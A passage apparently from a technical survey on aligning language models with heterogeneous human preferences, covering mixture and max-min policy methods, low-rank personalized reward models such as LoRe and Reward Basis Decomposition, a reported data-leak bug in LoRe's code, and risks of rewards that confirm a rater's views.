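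The MoE-DPO experiment combined film reviews with Amazon book reviews. Sentiment scores rose from 0.603 to 0.639 on films and from 0.648 to 0.734 on books. Both groups wanted positive reviews, so the experiment tests whether the method can handle two subjects but not whether it can handle raters who disagree.

The combined policy picks one component at random, with probability $w_k(x)$, and answers as that component would. Bohne and colleagues score responses by $r=\log\sum_kw_k\exp(r_k)$, a smooth version of the highest reward that any type gives. With equal weights, A and C in the example above each score 2.36 and B scores 1.78. The mixture therefore favours responses that one type loves, which is nearly the opposite of protecting the worst-off type.

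### Mixing policies after training

The method that Wang and colleagues call mixing preference optimization, or MPO, needs one trained policy per objective and no further reinforcement learning. It multiplies the policies' probabilities together:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\omega_k},\qquad \sum_k\omega_k=1.$$

They first normalize each reward by subtracting $\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(\lambda r_k)]$, so adding a constant to a reward has no effect. They prove that the best policy for the max-min objective then has the product form, and they find the exponents $\omega_k$ by sampling responses from the original model. After normalization, $J_k(\pi)$ equals $-\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)$, the negative of the regret formula given earlier. Max-min on normalized rewards therefore minimizes the largest regret, where regret includes the penalty for moving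 away from the original model.

Suppose the original model gives A, B and C equal probability and $\lambda=1$. Type 1's policy gives them 71, 26 and 4 per cent, and type 2's gives them 4, 18 and 79. We raise type 1's probabilities to the power 0.48 and type 2's to the power 0.52, which equalizes the two types' losses. Multiplying the results and normalizing gives 29, 39 and 32 per cent. B is the most likely response, although neither policy ranks it first. Averaging the two policies' probabilities instead would give B only 22 per cent.

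Wang and colleagues tested MPO with Qwen 2.5-7B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged how often each policy beat the original model on each objective. The table gives each policy's lowest win rate across the three objectives.

| Method | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Averaging the policies' parameters (Reward Soups) | 44.8% | 50.0% |
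| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

With the weak penalty, every method left at least one objective worse than before training. MaxMin-RLHF used existing reward models, while MPO's policies were trained on the study's own preference data, so some of the gap between them may reflect the quality of the rewards. MPO requires the developer to keep every policy in memory. Its formula multiplies the probabilities of whole responses, so multiplying them token by token during generation is only an approximation. MPO also assumes that the developer already knows which preference each comparison expresses. Wang and colleagues leave unobserved types to future work, though EM-DPO could supply the separate policies that MPO needs.

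None of the experiments in this section tested whether the methods can find types among real raters and serve them, since the researchers either simulated the raters or sorted the comparisons by criterion. Such a test would need rater identifiers, which the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets include. It would also have to evaluate the final policy on held-out choices by the same raters.

### Objections to protecting the worst-off

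**Tiny or spurious types.** The max-min and regret rules don't depend on how many people belong to each type. Suppose the minority in the earlier pair is 1 per cent of raters instead of 30. Under a pooled policy, the majority would lose almost nothing and the minority 3.0 points each. Equalizing what the two types lose brings both to 0.57, so 99 people lose 0.57 points each to save one person about 2.5. The same would happen if the tiny type were an artefact of EM.

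The damage a spurious type does depends on how it arose. A type made up of careless raters has a nearly flat reward, so its regret is small whatever the policy does. Under max-min without normalization, the same type could have the lowest reward for every response, and training would then focus on it without learning which responses are better. A few raters who always made the same choice can distort both the regret rule and max-min, because their fitted reward can grow without limit. The earlier remedies, a penalty on large weights and a comparison of restarts, therefore matter more here.

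**Cost to the majority.** Defenders of max-min reply that a system many people depend on should not be bad for any group, and that an average would accept a large harm to a few for a small gain to many. The developer does not have to pick an extreme. She can minimize

$$\frac1\tau\log\sum_kw_k\,e^{\tau R_k},$$

which is close to the average regret when $\tau$ is near zero and close to the largest regret when $\tau$ is large. If she must choose one response for the population with the 1 per cent minority, this objective selects the majority's favourite until $\tau$ passes about 1.04. She could instead maximize the average while keeping every type's regret below a fixed limit. Either way, she has to state how much the majority should give up, which max-min decides for her.

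**Raters' incentives.** In the three-response example, type 1 raters favour A over B by 1 point, so they pick A 73 per cent of the time. If they answered as though all their rewards were four times as large, they would pick it 98 per cent of the time, and both the regret rule and the average would switch from B to A. Rules that ignore the types' shares are also vulnerable to small groups of coordinated accounts, which could form a type of their own and get as much protection as a million ordinary users. The pooled reward can be manipulated too, which is a reason to limit the influence of any small group under every rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems of learned voting rules.

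### Known groups and separate policies

If the developer already knows each rater's group, she can skip the clustering. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) proposed group-robust preference optimization for this case. Like DPO, it needs no reward model. During training it gives more weight to groups with a high loss, meaning those whose comparisons the policy predicts badly. But raters who choose at random have a high loss even under the best possible policy, so training may concentrate on a group it cannot help. Subtracting from each group's loss the loss of a policy trained on that group alone would turn the measure into a form of regret.

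Known groups also have to match differences in people's tastes. The evidence on demographics showed that countries and age bands rarely do so closely. Protecting the worst-off age band does not help people with a minority taste if they are spread evenly across all age bands.

The remaining option is to give each type its own policy. Type 1 would get A and type 2 would get C, for a reward of 3 each. No single response gives both types that much. If the developer recognizes a user's type with probability $p$ and a wrong guess gives the user 0, separate policies yield an expected reward of $3p$. This is better than B for type 1 only if $p$ exceeds two thirds, and for type 2 only if $p$ exceeds one half. One well-chosen question can identify the type reliably enough, because a type 1 user asked to choose between A and C picks A 95 per cent of the time.

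Separate policies take more resources to train, store and check for safety than a single policy, and a user's type may change. Some answers also affect people other than the user, such as a summary for a divided committee or a refusal to help with something harmful. Even with separate policies, the developer needs an objective for these cases that weighs the different rewards of the people affected against each other.

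## How to build each rater's reward from a few shared components

A rater may share a taste for short answers with one type and a taste for formal language with another, so no single type describes her well. Low-rank reward models handle such raters by learning a few reward directions from everyone's comparisons and giving each rater her own mixture of them. These models work on simulated raters, but in the best-controlled test so far on real people's comparisons, the personal mixtures predicted choices no better than one well-fitted shared reward.

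### The model

A pretrained model converts a prompt and a response $y$ into an embedding $e(y)$, a list of $d$ numbers that summarizes them. Rater $u$ has the reward

$$r_u(y)=e(y)^\top V w_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\big(e(y)\cdot v_k\big).$$

All raters share $K$ reward directions, the columns $v_k$ of the matrix $V$. A response gets a score along each direction, and rater $u$'s reward is the sum of these scores weighted by $w_{uk}$. Suppose one direction measures brevity and another accuracy. A rater with weights of 3 and 1 then gives a reward of 11 to a response that scores 2 for brevity and 5 for accuracy. The Bradley–Terry formula turns rewards into choice probabilities as before.

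If every rater puts a weight of one on a single direction and zero on the rest, each direction is one type's reward, and the model is a mixture of $K$ types. A rater with a weight of one half on each of two directions has a reward halfway between them. A responsibility of one half instead means that she has one reward or the other and the analyst can't tell which.

With 1,000 raters and embeddings of length 4,096, a separate linear reward for each rater takes about 4.1 million numbers. If the raters instead share five directions, the directions take $5\times4{,}096=20{,}480$ numbers and the raters' weights take another 5,000, for a total of 25,480.

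Having fewer weights to estimate matters most for a rater who has made only ten comparisons. A model with 4,096 separate weights for her could almost always fit her ten answers perfectly, even if she had chosen at random, so a perfect fit would be little help in predicting her next choice. With five shared directions, the model has only five weights to estimate for her, though even these estimates will be rough. If two responses typically differ by one point on a direction, ten answers leave a standard error of at least $1/\sqrt{10/4}\approx0.63$ on its weight, so a weight of 1 is hard to distinguish from zero. A hundred answers could reduce the error to 0.2.

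Other raters must also supply enough data to fit the directions. A thousand raters with ten comparisons each give 10,000 answers, fewer than the 25,480 numbers in the model. The developer needs more answers or a penalty that keeps the directions from fitting noise.

### LoRe

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fit the directions and weights together. If $D_u$ is the set of rater $u$'s comparisons, in each of which she chose $a$ over $b$, they minimize

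$$\sum_u\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{(a,b)\in D_u}-\log\Lambda\big(r_u(a)-r_u(b)\big).$$

Dividing by the size of $D_u$ gives every rater the same influence, however many comparisons she made. Each rater's weights must be nonnegative and sum to one. When a new rater arrives, the developer freezes the directions and fits only her weights.

They tested the method on three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated raters, who each score responses with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models. In the Reddit data, 40 workers compared summaries of posts. PRISM has conversations by real people from many countries, and they had fewer than four comparisons per person. The baselines were the pretrained reward model Skywork, a pooled linear reward on Skywork's embeddings, variational preference learning, and a prototype model called PAL. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new pairs, first for raters in the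 training data and then for new raters.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse raters | Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training rater | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward | 78.4 / 76.1 | 56.3 / 57.3 | 58.8 / 57.3 |
| Pooled reward | 86.3 / 86.4 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 64.0 / 61.0 |
| Variational preference learning | 86.4 / 86.5 | 63.4 / 62.7 | 64.6 / 58.2 |
| PAL | 85.0 / 86.5 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 70.8 / 59.0 |
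| LoRe | 94.3 / 93.3 | 66.2 / 66.7 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

The PersonalLLM raters have exactly the kind of reward that LoRe assumes, so LoRe's lead on them shows only that the fitting works. More strikingly, LoRe beat the pooled reward by ten points for new PRISM raters after seeing about four comparisons from each person, a much larger gain than four answers should make possible.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in LoRe's released code that puts these figures in doubt. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text included brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by punctuation. When they corrected the error, accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained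 reward. They report that the error affected the published accuracies, according to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

The error doesn't fully explain the published table. A pooled reward could have learned to spot the brackets too, yet it scored only 61 to 64 per cent on PRISM. It is also unclear how much the error affected the other datasets. LoRe's advantage on real raters is unconfirmed until someone repeats the experiments.

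### Separating what raters share

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, splits each rater's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u.$$

The shared reward direction is $V\bar w$, and rater $u$'s own direction is $V(\bar w+\delta_u)$, where $\delta_u$ is that rater's deviation. Training maximizes the likelihood of all the comparisons, with separate penalties on the size of the shared direction and on the deviations. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training leaves a single reward for all raters, so the developer can measure how much the deviations add.

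The weights can also be negative, which lets one rater like what another dislikes. LoRe gives everyone the same reward when it has only one direction. Eldagla and colleagues compared their signed-weight method with LoRe on 60 simulated raters with conflicting tastes. With one direction, their method scored 89 per cent and LoRe scored 51. LoRe caught up when it had two directions, since it could use one as the reverse of the other.

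On 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the pretrained reward predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out choices. With five or more directions, Reward Basis Decomposition did about 3 percentage points better than the pretrained reward, and corrected LoRe did about 3 points worse. LoRe overfitted, predicting 99.5 per cent of choices in its training pairs but only 61 per cent in new ones. A model with five directions and 200 sets of weights has 21,480 parameters, and there were roughly 27,000 training comparisons, so a low-rank model can still be too flexible without a suitable penalty.

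The 3-point gain came entirely from the shared direction, since setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Removing the penalty on deviations did not change this result, nor did keeping only the 37 raters with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a rater's own direction predicted her choices about as well as another rater's direction did.

Part of the shared direction's performance also comes from careful fitting. On one split of the Community Alignment data, it scored 70.5 per cent, while a plain logistic fit of a single direction scored 64.9. Both methods fit a single reward to the same comparisons, so the gap must come from differences in training, such as the penalty. A developer who compares a personalized model with a poorly fitted pooled reward could mistake the gain from better fitting for a benefit of personalization.

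### How much the null result shows

A method that finds no personal differences may be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues built some into their test data. Among simulated raters, a rater's own direction predicted 91 per cent of her choices, while a single direction for everyone predicted 52 per cent. They also altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent with only 15 comparisons per person.

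However, the planted difference was large, half the size of a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If typical differences were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, only a 64th of their length would lie along any one direction, so the planted signal would be 32 times the normal variation there. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, but the test mainly shows that the method can find strong, simple conflicts. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a different form.

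The embeddings may also lack the features on which raters differ. They came from Skywork, whose training on ordinary comparisons favoured qualities that people agree on. If it represents humour poorly, no mixture of directions can separate raters who like jokes from those who don't. Most comparisons in these datasets may also pair a better answer with a worse one, so that general quality decides them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) avoids this by using pairs of equal general quality that differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs. It reports that current reward models struggle on these pairs, so there are personal differences left to learn, at least on pairs designed to contain them.

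### Why the directions have no fixed meaning

Suppose a developer has fitted the directions brevity and accuracy, and replaces them with their sum and their difference. The earlier response, which scored 2 and 5, now scores 7 and −3. If the rater's weights change from 3 and 1 to 2 and 1, her reward is still $2\times7-3=11$. The same substitution works for every rater and every response, so no comparison can show which pair of directions is the right one. In general, for any invertible $K\times K$ matrix $R$,

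$$V w_u=(VR)(R^{-1}w_u).$$

The data determine each rater's whole reward, at least for responses like those in the data, but not the separate directions. The comparisons alone therefore don't justify a label such as "the brevity direction".

Restricting the weights reduces the ambiguity but doesn't always remove it. With two directions and LoRe's restriction, every rater's reward lies on the line between them. If all the raters are in the middle of that line, the developer can move the two directions outwards along it and adjust the weights without changing any reward. This can't happen in a mixture of types, because each rater has only one direction.

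The split into shared and personal parts has a similar problem, since adding something to $\bar w$ and subtracting it from every deviation changes no prediction. Here the penalties determine the split. At the best fit, the average of the $V\delta_u$ equals the shared direction times the ratio of the shared penalty to the deviation penalty. Eldagla and colleagues used 0.01 and 10, a ratio of one thousandth, so the shared direction is almost exactly the average of the fitted raters' directions. That average differs from the population-average reward because the deviation penalty pulls the fitted raters towards one another. The fitted raters hardly differed, so the shared direction is close to a pooled reward and likewise tends to underweight people with strong views.

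To interpret the shared direction, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with 11 named concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses, one showing much of the concept and one showing little. The concept's direction was the average difference between the paired responses' embeddings. The researchers measured the cosine between each concept's direction and the shared direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They compared these cosines with those of 10,000 random directions.

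Seven concepts stood out from chance. Confidence had the highest cosine, 0.077, but that accounts for only about 0.6 per cent of the shared direction (the cosine squared). The concept directions also depended too much on which model wrote the examples for the test to be reliable. When a second model wrote examples for six concepts from the same prompts, the old and new directions had an average cosine of 0.67, and the two for "repetition" pointed in partly opposite ways (−0.25). A developer who reports that people reward confidence should therefore repeat the test with examples from several models.

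Even the shared direction can differ considerably between fits that make similar predictions. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 raters into halves and fitted each half separately. The two shared directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and both directions predicted the second half's choices almost equally well. Presumably the responses vary little along many of the 4,096 dimensions, so the directions can differ there with little effect on the scores. Comparing two fits by their predictions is therefore safer than comparing their directions.

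### Prototypes and guarantees

Earlier work reached a similar structure by another route. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that each rater has an ideal point in a learned space and prefers responses closer to it. The ideal point $a_u$ is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes $p_k$. If the learned map $f$ from embeddings to this space is linear and the points lie in the space itself, expanding the squared distance gives

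$$-\lVert f(y)-a_u\rVert^2=-\lVert f(y)\rVert^2+2\sum_k w_{uk}\,f(y)\cdot p_k-\lVert a_u\rVert^2.$$

The first term is common to all raters, and the middle term is a low-rank reward with the prototypes as directions. The last term is the same for every response, so it affects no choice. The first term matters when the best amount of something is neither the least nor the most possible. For example, a rater whose ideal answer has 300 words prefers it to answers of 100 or 900 words, and a reward linear in length cannot represent that preference.

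Chen and colleagues altered images with colour filters to create two tastes. On these images, PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, compared with 75.4 per cent for a single reward. On the Reddit summaries, adding prototypes barely changed accuracy for known raters, which was 59.3 per cent with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict labelling instructions had removed the disagreement, and note that the Reddit project kept only workers who agreed with the researchers. This explanation doesn't account for the null result on PRISM, which was built to capture differences.

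LoRe later replaced PAL's prototypes and networks with linear directions. With five components and 1,000 raters, LoRe trains 25,480 parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for PAL. Reward Basis Decomposition then removed the restriction on the weights.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give conditions under which sharing directions provably helps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rater's loss of value with $N$ raters, $n$ comparisons each and linear directions is at most about

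$$\sqrt{\frac{K(dK+NK)}{Nn}+\frac{K}{n}}.$$

Adding raters shrinks the first term, because everyone's comparisons help to learn the shared directions, which account for its $dK$. The last term shrinks only when each rater makes more comparisons. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{K/n}$ in the worst case, so halving a rater's loss takes about four times as many of her own comparisons, however many other people contribute.

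The theorem requires the raters' weights to be spread fairly evenly over all $K$ dimensions. If nobody in the sample cares about humour, the fit can't learn a humour direction, and the reward fitted for a new rater who does care will be poor. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) requires raters to cover only the directions that could change someone's best response. When they do, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates loses a bounded total amount of value over time. When they don't, the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of time.

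Kang's result assumes a minimum gap between each person's best response and the next best. This assumption is hard to believe for language models, which can produce many near-identical paraphrases of one answer, unless the analyst counts the paraphrases as the same answer. The condition still suggests that a developer gains more from recruiting raters whose tastes are not yet represented than from adding raters like those she already has.

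### How many directions, and how much data per rater

Bose and colleagues chose between 2 and 50 directions by testing on held-out data, which is sensible if the pairs are new. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns, because splitting up pairs from one turn could put the same response in both the training and test sets. Their method's accuracy on Community Alignment was about the same with 1 direction as with 20, so one can't determine the number of directions from these data. This is also what one would expect if the personal parts carry no usable information. A developer should first check whether any personal weights improve on the shared reward, then use the smallest number of directions that gives nearly all of that improvement.

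Raters can also be grouped into clusters that each share one reward. Park and colleagues assign each person to the cluster whose reward makes that person's choices most probable, much like EM with hard assignment. More clusters fit each person's tastes better but leave less data for each reward. When Aouad and colleagues simulated personas who made five comparisons each, two types beat the pooled reward, but three and five types did worse than two. They suggest that thinner data or poor local solutions of EM could be the cause. The sign estimator, which ignores who answered, beat all of these methods.

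The shared reward is the baseline that personal weights must beat for new raters. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared parts on 140 people, froze them, and learned a deviation for each of 60 others. The pretrained reward scored 63.8 per cent on these 60.

| Comparisons from each new rater | Shared reward only | With her own deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
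| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting showed no benefit with up to 50 comparisons, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they don't prove that it does harm. A developer can start each rater with the shared reward and depart from it only when her data strongly support a different one. The Bayesian model that gives each demonstrator a reward near the population's uses the same kind of shrinkage.

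*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a fit like LoRe's to build a jury of reward models, one for each annotator. If the personal weights carry as little information as in these tests, the models will mostly vote alike, and the developer could mistake this for agreement among the annotators.

### Rewards that confirm a rater's preferences

A developer can use personal rewards without a separate policy for each rater. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) notes that one shared model can write several responses and the personal reward can select among them. This selection can greatly amplify a mild preference. Suppose a rater chooses answers that agree with her politics 60 per cent of the time, half of the model's responses agree with her, and her reward depends only on that agreement. If the system always shows her the highest-scoring of eight responses, she will see one that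 agrees with her 99.6 per cent of the time.

Her later feedback can't correct this, because she is almost never offered a disagreeing answer. Accuracy on her held-out choices won't reveal it either, since the reward correctly predicts which answer she is more likely to pick. The theory doesn't account for it, because Kang's measure of loss treats the response that a rater's reward ranks highest as the best one for her.

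Choosing answers at random with probability proportional to $\exp(r_u)$ would show her an agreeing answer about 59 per cent of the time, close to her own rate. It would also show her more of the answers she likes less, including some that are simply worse.

A developer could instead personalize only style, such as length and tone, and keep accuracy and safety in the shared reward. The split between $\bar w$ and $\delta_u$ allows this in principle, because she can require $\delta_u$ to be zero along chosen directions. She would first have to define an accuracy direction from outside evidence, such as expert-checked answers, because the raters' comparisons can't identify one.
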